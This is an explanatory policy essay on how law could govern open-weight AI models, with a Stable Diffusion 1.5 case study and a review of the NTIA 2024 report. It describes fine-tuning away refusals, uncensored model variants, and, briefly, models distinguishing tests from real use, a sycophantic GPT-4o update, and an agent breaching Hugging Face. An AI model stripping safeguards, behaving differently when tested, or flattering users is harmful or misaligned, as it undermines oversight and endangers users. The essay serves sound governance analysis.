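# Regulating open-weight AI models by capability and misuse, or by release

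## Open-weight models and the three things a rule can target

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all published such models. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service. Lawmakers disagree about what should trigger a legal duty when a developer publishes weights: the publication itself, the model's dangerous capabilities, or the unlawful acts people commit with it.

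### What a developer publishes

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a large collection of numeric values arranged in a particular way, called the architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts these values. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. The trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it without paying to train it again.

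People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, inspect, change and share it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training code and data, so a user can alter the finished model but can't rebuild it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that someone with only the weights can't, for example, retrain the model on a different mix of data, change its training objective or try another architecture.

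Open-weight models also differ in their licences. In *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, the G7 digital ministers (May 2026) proposed the label "Open Weights AI" for weights under a true open-source licence and "Weights Available AI" for weights whose licence restricts commercial use, certain countries or certain purposes. The distinction makes little difference to control after release, because the files run even for uses the licence forbids. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

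Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less data and computing power than the original training. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1% of the original computation. The largest case they knew of in 2024, leaving aside a small robotics model, used about 14%. Developers fine-tune general models to draft legal documents, write medical notes or work in minority languages.

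Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but those refusals depend on the model's weights, so further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI co-wrote, warns that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

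### Which controls end with a download

Toh and Jain list the main controls available to a developer that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not reverse the release.

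For a downloaded copy, every control on Toh and Jain's list ends:

- **Monitoring.** The copy runs on its owner's machine, and the developer receives no record of the requests.
- **Suspending accounts.** The owner doesn't need an account.
- **Updating safeguards.** The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and the owner can leave them switched off.
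- **Withdrawing the model.** The developer can delete its own upload and ask others to delete theirs. Bengio and colleagues think removal from the big sites is a real barrier to casual misusers, but it doesn't touch copies on private machines or uploads elsewhere, as happened with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute describes the loss of these options as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Safeguards the developer built into the model before release do carry over. Trained refusals work until someone removes them with further training. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer because fine-tuning can't simply restore an ability the model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

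Some control passes to hosts, the sites and cloud companies that store models for download or run them for others. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people will use them through a host. A host that runs a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models the main remaining points of control.

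Hosts have trouble with modified versions, though, because someone can change a model, rename it and upload it again without the original terms of use. Researchers can sometimes infer a modified version's parent from its weights, or plant a watermark in the weights beforehand, but Tse and colleagues concede that a determined person can defeat both methods.

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to strip safeguards from those models too. Toh and Jain reply that the provider can detect such an attack and cut the attacker off.

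### Three triggers for a legal duty

A release-based rule takes effect when someone publishes a model's weights, whatever the model can do. It might require the publisher to notify a regulator or get a licence. It might also relieve the publisher of duties. Bengio and colleagues note that some people want extra requirements for open-weight models, while others want exemptions.

A capability-based rule sets a developer's duties by what its model can do, and it applies equally to open and closed models. Such a law could require any developer whose model can give real help with a biological weapon to report the finding and secure the model.

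A conduct-based rule applies to an unlawful act, such as fraud, hacking or making abuse imagery, whatever tool the offender used. Much ordinary criminal law already works this way.

A rule can also target companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the central debate as one between regulating models and regulating their uses, and propose instead regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced models.

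The triggers differ in how easily an official can tell when they have been met. Publication is normally a public event, but a staged release can make it unclear when publication happened. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through a service, and published the full weights last. A release-based rule would have to specify which of those steps counts. Capability has to be established by testing, and the results can be disputed. Courts are used to judging unlawful conduct, but they usually do so after the harm has occurred.

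### One model, from training to a ransom demand

Heron is a hypothetical model that a company trains using 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation. Tests show that Heron can find and exploit flaws in common business software. The company trains it to refuse requests for attacks, then uploads the weights to a hosting site.

A programmer irritated by the model's refusals removes them by fine-tuning over a weekend and uploads the result as Heron-Free. A security firm downloads it to probe its clients' networks, with their permission. An extortionist downloads the same file, breaks into a hospital's billing system and demands a ransom.

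| Step | Release-based rule | Capability-based rule | Conduct-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains and tests Heron | No duty yet | Binds the developer once Heron crosses the threshold | No duty |
| Developer publishes the weights | Binds the developer | Still binds the developer, and may set conditions on publication | No duty, unless publishing forms part of an offence |
| Programmer makes and uploads Heron-Free | Binds the programmer if the rule covers modified versions | Binds the programmer only if the rule treats a modifier as a developer | No duty, unless the programmer means to help an offender |
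| Site hosts both models | Binds the host if the rule covers distribution | Binds the host only if the rule names hosts | Binds a host that knowingly helps an offender |
| Security firm uses Heron-Free | No duty | No duty, unless the rule names business users | No breach while the clients consent |
| Extortionist attacks the hospital | No duty | No duty | Binds the extortionist |

Under the EU's AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become its "provider" and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, or 10^25 FLOP for Heron. Fine-tuning at the usual 1% would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 33 times less, and even fine-tuning at 14% would use less than half the limit. Removing refusals probably takes far less than 1%, so the programmer who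 removed Heron's safeguard in a weekend would not count as a provider.

The programmer also hasn't made Heron more capable, only removed its refusals. If the developer tested Heron only with its refusals in place, the results may be a poor guide to what Heron-Free can do, and no one has to test Heron-Free before people use it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should measure what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. They add that an open-weight model may need to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because every kind of user gets it at once.

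At the last step, only the conduct-based rule applies to the person who did the harm, and it can be enforced only if the police find them. If Heron had been closed, the developer's records might have linked the attack to an account. With Heron-Free, the developer has no such records, so investigators have to work from the ransom payment and the traces in the hospital's network. It is unsettled whether anyone further up the chain should answer for the attack. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

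### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability-based rule needs a threshold at which extra duties begin. This can be a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability as measured by tests, or a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation used as a proxy for that level.

The AI Act uses training compute as evidence of capability. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model falls into the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Heron, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above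 the European threshold but below the American one.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, about a thousand A100s would take a year to perform 10^25 operations.

Compute is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Using more compute costs more, so small firms tend to stay below a regulatory threshold. Compute is also a rough measure of ability, since models trained with more of it generally perform better. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is more accurate, but it costs more, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real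 use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments have agencies able to run good evaluations, cost and compute may be the only workable proxies.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less training compute. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with half the European figure could therefore perform like one trained with two and a half to ten times that figure.

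In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) adds that a developer can stay under a compute threshold by having the model do more computation each time it answers. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then take only 10^24, but still considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening. Heim and Koessler, who defend these thresholds, similarly want to use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use capability tests to help decide what the developer must do.

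### Using the triggers together

A legislature can combine triggers. A law covering Heron could require capability tests for any model above a compute threshold, and a further test with the refusals removed if the developer plans to publish the weights. It could also require hosts to remove versions built for crime, and leave the extortionist to be prosecuted under the hacking statutes.

Tse and colleagues propose their own combination, in which a risk assessment that gives heavy weight to capability determines how a developer may release a model. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even allowing for malicious fine-tuning, the developer publishes the weights in full. At a middle level of risk, it releases them in stages or only to approved users. Above a red line, it suspends the release.

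Few people would repeal the law against hacking hospitals, but they disagree about what duties the developer, the programmer and the host should have before an attack happens. Some would require the developer to test Heron because of what it can do, whether or not its weights are open. Others would require more if the weights are published, because the developer then loses control of the model. Others would first ask how much risk Heron adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Still others would place no special duty on the developer and would spend the money on catching extortionists.

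## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the attempt to withdraw a published model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model that turns a written description into a picture. The New York company Runway built it with funding from Stability AI and published the weights in October 2022. In August 2024 Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page. By then a researcher had found images of child sexual abuse in the training data, and offenders were using the model to make new ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as "particularly implicated" in producing such material.

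### The finding in the training data

The model's developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset that the non-profit LAION gathered from the web. Each of its more than five billion entries pairs a caption with a link to an image. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, published a report on the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

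Nobody could check five billion images by eye, so the researchers compared the images' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of abuse images already on record. They used cryptographic and perceptual hashes and also analysed the images themselves, according to McHale (2023), a blogger summarising the news site 404 Media. A cryptographic hash depends on a file's exact contents, so changing a single pixel changes the hash. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks and usually still matches after someone resizes or lightly edits the image.

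The search found more than 3,000 suspected instances. Outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, just over 1,000 according to 404 Media (2024), or about one entry in five million. The true number is probably higher, because hash matching only detects images already catalogued.

It isn't clear how much those images contributed to what the model can do. In an earlier report, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, had found that people could make realistic abuse imagery with open-source image models. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* presents the LAION-5B result as a further discovery about how developers had trained such models. A model may produce a kind of image that wasn't in its training data by combining things it learned separately. Removing every known abuse image from a dataset is worth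 doing for the victims' sake, but it might not remove a model's ability to produce such images.

Thiel wanted action on both the data and the model. The Observatory asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that, for the older version of Stable Diffusion, "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," particularly those that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abuse images. Thiel also criticised Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for doing too little to stop people making images of children.

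### What Runway removed

LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version about eight months later, in 2024, prepared with the Stanford group and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the United Kingdom. The cleanup did not change models already trained in 2022. Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old data.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, as The Star (2024) reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal came more than eight months after Thiel's report and almost two years after the model's release. In a statement the next day, which ABC News also carried, Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. The company presented the deletion as routine maintenance,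 so it was hardly a determined attempt to recall the model.

Ordinary users noticed at once, because software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working. A Hugging Face user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a notice that the page was gone and advised others, "Use other instead of this."

In November 2025, about fifteen months after the removal, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* identified modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse imagery. That finding covers modified versions of all open-weight image models, so it can't show how much Runway's deletion reduced the use of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The deletion may have deterred some casual users, but it did not end the wider problem.

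### Why deletion is not a recall

Runway could not recall Stable Diffusion 1.5 the way a car maker recalls a faulty car. A car maker has a list of buyers, each of whom has one car. Runway had no list of the people who had downloaded the model, and any of them could make any number of complete, working copies or put the files back online at a new address, as a mirror.

A host can find a plain duplicate easily enough. It computes the cryptographic hash of the withdrawn file, compares every upload with it and blocks the matches. The method fails once anyone changes the weights, even slightly, because the hash then changes completely. Three common kinds of modification defeat it:

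- **Fine-tuning** changes the file even when it alters only a few of the weights.
- **Compression** stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. The model behaves almost as before, but the file is different.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The result has several parents, and may resemble none of them closely.

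When people compress or merge models, the host loses track of the original, even though few of them are trying to hide anything. They mostly do it to save memory or to combine two useful skills.

Labels of origin help only if they are accurate. On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model writes its description and can leave out the parent model or name the wrong one. The configuration file usually gives the model's architecture, but this is weak evidence of descent, because a developer can train a new model from scratch using someone else's architecture.

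### How many modified versions there are

Two studies have counted models on Hugging Face whose makers removed the safeguards. They show how modified versions spread on the largest model host, but both deal mainly with language models, so their totals don't measure how many models derive from Stable Diffusion.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use "uncensored" language models, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in all. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one person or automated program can download the same model many times.

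Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of these models (16.5%) as not for all audiences. The flag is a warning label, and the flagged models were still on the site when the researchers counted them.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted repositories, the pages on which people post models or datasets. The researchers searched with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates. They then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort the candidates, and it rejected about 30% as false positives. The other 12,360 fell into four groups:

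| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with safeguards removed | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed copy of such a model | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merge | 547 | 4% |
| Dataset for removing safeguards | 178 | 1% |

If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 original models, the 8,164 compressed copies would stay up unless it searched for them separately, and it could not find them using a hash of the original file. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, or relied on one by default. Many users of those applications may never visit the page where the model first appeared.

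The difference between the 2025 and 2026 totals doesn't measure a year's growth, because the first study counted models and the second counted repositories, which can contain duplicates of the same weights. GPT-5 will also have misclassified some candidates. Uncensored models have legitimate users too, including novelists and security testers like the firm in the Heron example, so neither total shows how many models were built for abuse.

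### Testing a model's ancestry

When labels and file hashes fail, an investigator can compare how two models behave. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether one language model descends from another. The tester sends both models the same prompts, measures how often their outputs agree, and compares that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model tends to agree with its original more than an unrelated model would. The tester needs only the suspect model's outputs, so the method also works on a model available only through an online service.

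Of the matches the test reported, 90–95% were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true descendants (its recall). If a host held 1,000 descendants of a withdrawn model, the test would miss 100 to 200 of them.

False matches could be a bigger problem at that scale, because true descendants would be rare among the models on a large host. Suppose the host has 700,000 models, 1,000 of them descendants, and the test wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then produce about 7,000 false matches alongside 800 to 900 true ones, so only about one in nine flagged models would be a true descendant. A host could reasonably use such a test to decide which models to examine more closely, but deleting models on the result alone would be reckless.

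The method was also built for light customisation such as fine-tuning. Models that have been merged, or retrained at length to disguise them, are harder to trace, and an image model such as Stable Diffusion would need a different test because its outputs are pictures. Even a correct match identifies only the parent model, and a prosecutor also needs to know who changed it.

### The UK offence

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute child abuse images, including AI-generated ones. But no offence specifically covered fine-tuning a model to produce such images or selling that model to offenders. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, is meant to close that gap.

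Section 72 creates the offence for England and Wales. It covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for use in creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images, and anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition includes both model weights and a website that runs the model for paying customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act has parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, though the Scottish definition of an abuse image is narrower.

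A person charged with possession has a defence if they prove that they received the file without requesting it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possession or supply also has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This second defence could help someone who downloads a merged model without knowing that one of the models in it was built for abuse, but it isn't available to a person charged with making or adapting the tool.

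The Act gives hosts more protection. Its term "internet service provider" includes any service available over the internet, which would cover a site such as Hugging Face. A provider that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This section doesn't require providers to search for such files. Section 77 contains a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for running or moderating an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse.

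The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The statute contains no express exemption for developers, so the protection of general-purpose developers depends on the words "made or adapted for use". Runway built Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make pictures of all kinds, so a court is unlikely to treat the original as a tool made for abuse. Someone who fine-tuned the same weights on abuse images would clearly fall within the offence.

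The harder cases lie between those two. Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's filter to make legal adult images, and offenders then use the modified model to make illegal ones. The hobbyist has made abuse easier, but apparently without adapting the model for that use. A prosecutor would need evidence of purpose, such as the training images, the file's name or how its maker advertised it. Most of the 12,360 repositories in the 2026 count would probably fall outside the offence for the same reason.

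Parliament also had to deal with testing, because anyone who prompts a model to check whether it can produce abuse imagery risks committing a crime. When the UK government proposed a wider testing defence, it explained that this risk leaves developers unable to tell when their safeguards fail. Section 111 of the Act lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to this offence and to listed related offences, including making indecent images of children. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until the regulations exist.

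The main offence, in section 72, was slower to take effect. Under section 255, it comes into force only on a day the Secretary of State appoints, and in late August 2026 the official text still listed it as not in force. In October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance on similar new offences covering "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people.

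### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American statute in this area, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers intimate images but not the models that can generate them. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes "knowingly publishing" such images without the subject's consent a crime, whether they are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

Platforms had a further year to prepare for their own duties, which took effect on 19 May 2026. They must offer a way to request removal, and must take down an image and its known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), enforces this part of the Act and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply. It separately suggests that companies give each request a tracking number so that victims can follow its progress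 (FTC, 2026). The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The penalty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user content.

A site that hosts models might well count as such a forum, but the removal duty would apply to intimate images on the site, not to model weights. A victim could have a fake photograph taken down within two days while the model that produced it stayed online. The duty to remove "known identical copies" also has the same weakness as matching model files by hash, because a cropped or recoloured copy is no longer identical.

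The process depends on someone making a request. This can work for photographs, which victims or their friends may come across, but it would be a poor way to find models. A person can't tell by looking at a model file that an offender has trained it on their likeness, and may learn of it only when the images appear.

### What conduct-based law can reach

Most of the recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. According to the UK government's factsheet, the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It also found a web page linking to models tuned to the likenesses of 128 named victims. The IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in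 the whole of 2025.

These are counts of what analysts found, and they rise when analysts search harder or the public reports more. But that alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 13 videos to 3,443. Video generators also improved a great deal over the same period.

Prosecutors can act on such material without any special law about AI models. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abuse images. Investigators learned of him because Instagram, where he was sharing images, had reported his account. Nothing in the model or its download page would have led them to him. An offender who runs the model at home and shares nothing is much harder to find.

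A conduct-based rule has the advantage of leaving lawful users alone. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had many lawful users, and a ban on publishing image models would have taken the tool from them as well as from offenders. The British offence also partly addresses the common objection that criminal law takes effect too late, because police can act against someone who builds or sells an abuse model before any customer has used it. By then, however, the maker may already have trained the model on images of real victims. Police also have to identify the maker, who can upload the model under a false name from a country that won't cooperate.

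Hosts could narrow that gap. Under the UK Act, though, a host is liable only once it knows what it is hosting, so a cautious company has little reason to examine its own files. The law could require large hosts to scan for purpose-built abuse models and report them. The error rates in ancestry testing suggest that such a duty would need human review and a way for uploaders to appeal. The EU puts duties on some people who modify models, but its compute threshold would not cover a weekend of fine-tuning like the one that produced Heron-Free.

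None of these laws would have made anyone check LAION-5B before October 2022. A compute threshold wouldn't have either, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A simple duty to compare training images with existing hash lists probably would have caught many of the images that Thiel found, because Thiel relied on the same technique. The duty would make sense for closed models too. But if the developer of a closed model discovers the problem late, it can shut the model down and retrain it, whereas Runway could only delete its own copy.

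## The 2024 US government report and the test of added risk

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful open-weight models and report back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, called for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's report, appeared in July. It was the first full official American answer to whether the government should restrict the publication of weights. NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence first and be ready to act on it.

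The order confined the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that can do seriously dangerous things or could easily be modified to do them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model that refuses dangerous requests still counts. NTIA set the minimum at 10 billion parameters and conceded that this left out many capable models. The image models that offenders use to make abuse imagery, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, are far smaller.

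### Why NTIA chose monitoring

In a chapter on *Policy Approaches*, NTIA compared three options. One was to restrict publication, for example by banning it for certain classes of model, requiring a licence or controlling exports. Supporters argued that this would keep dangerous abilities away from people who could never train such a model themselves. NTIA saw several drawbacks. Outside researchers would find it harder to inspect leading models, which would slow safety research, and investment might move to countries with looser rules. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risk would remain whatever the United States did. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

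At the other extreme, the government could leave open-weight models alone or promote them with subsidies and procurement rules. That would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would leave officials badly placed to understand new risks. It preferred that the government monitor the models and prepare to intervene. Monitoring had drawbacks too, including disclosure duties for companies, and NTIA admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity for it.

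NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would also have made it harder to gather better evidence, because researchers do most of their work on models that are already public.

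### Indicators, thresholds and responses

Under NTIA's plan, the government would keep a list of specific risks. For each risk, it would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one, and work out in advance what it might do if the threshold was reached. The indicators would include technical ones, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate outside systems, and social ones, such as how widely people had adopted a system.

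In its *Recommendations*, NTIA emphasized leading indicators, which are early signs of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The most obvious is what closed models can already do, since open-weight models tend to catch up. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway". It wanted the government to measure the runway and to have independent or government auditors test the leading closed models, requiring the tests where the law allowed. Officials would use parameter counts and training compute only as a first screen. NTIA noted that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had already beaten a Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

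An appendix examines the risk that a model helps someone inside the country build a weapon. Its two indicators are how much training the person would still need and how hard the materials are to get. In the table below, "models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning services for closed models.

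| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
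| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

NTIA offered this grid to show how officials might reason and didn't propose it as policy, but it still shows the trigger NTIA had in mind. The executive order's question was about release, while the grid's responses depend on what a model enables people to do. Limits on open weights are one possible response, always alongside limits on closed models. These limits are the only suggested response in two of the sixteen cells, where the law already controls the materials tightly and the weapon-maker needs little training.

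Under NTIA's test, a restriction was justified only if a risk crossed its threshold and the added risks of publication substantially outweighed the added benefits. Officials also had to consider whether a measure elsewhere would work better, such as controls on physical materials or better filters against fraudulent email. The other considerations were whether a restriction would be lawful and whether other countries would adopt something similar.

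### After the change of administration

NTIA's advice was not binding. Six months after the report, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, ending its requirement that developers of certain large models give the government safety-test results. NTIA had cited that requirement as an early step in collecting evidence. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-source and open-weight models, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

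The plan was closest to an option that NTIA had considered but not chosen, which was to promote openness. Developers remained free to publish model weights under either policy. But the 2024 report had also recommended setting thresholds and preparing responses, and that advice no longer had the executive order behind it. The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with a testing framework.

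### Marginal risk, step by step

NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Academics had proposed this test a few months earlier. In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question and said there was little evidence about it. The same group then turned the idea into a six-step procedure, borrowing from the way computer-security specialists model threats. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried it on fake sexual images of real people:

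1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across sites.
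4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to one person's likeness, and then people with no technical skill can use the result. The developer of a closed model can block such requests.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Acting against versions built for the purpose is.
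6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if every future model had strong safeguards, people could go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models posed considerable marginal risk in this case. They followed the same steps for software that finds security flaws automatically and rated the marginal risk low. Attackers already had free tools, and there was no sign that anyone had succeeded with an open-weight model. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix flaws. Kapoor and colleagues made that rating in early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By July 2026 an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, so a regulator would have to redo the analysis before relying on it.

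Steps two and three are easy to skip. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which open language models gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, although the information was already on the internet. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls one MIT study "a cautionary tale" because it made no comparison with closed models or a web search. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their procedure and found six incomplete. They add that those studies may well be right about the dangers, but can't by themselves show that open-weight models increase them.

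The procedure's designers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, doesn't account for the downsides of not publishing, and covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

NTIA's own version of the test has three conditions. The risk must differ between open and closed models. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. And future releases must add to the risk from weights already published, which a restriction can't recall. NTIA warned against taking this as permission to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

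### Publishing now or waiting

Existing alternatives don't reach everyone at the same time. A state agency may be able to steal a closed model's weights, train its own model on the outputs, or use a foreign release, while a small hospital's security team can do none of these. Commey's paper uses a mathematical model of that difference to compare four policies: keeping an AI model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions.

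The main variables are the rates at which sophisticated attackers (λ<sub>S</sub>) and defenders (λ<sub>D</sub>) find an adequate substitute while the model stays closed. A group's average wait is one divided by its rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

Suppose the model is worth q to a group that has it. Publishing now then raises the group's expected capability at time t by

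q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

The second factor is the probability that the group would still have no substitute by then. With the starting values and q set to 1 for both groups, publication adds 0.39 to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. Withholding would therefore set the defenders back more than the attackers. Commey proves that, in this model, withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

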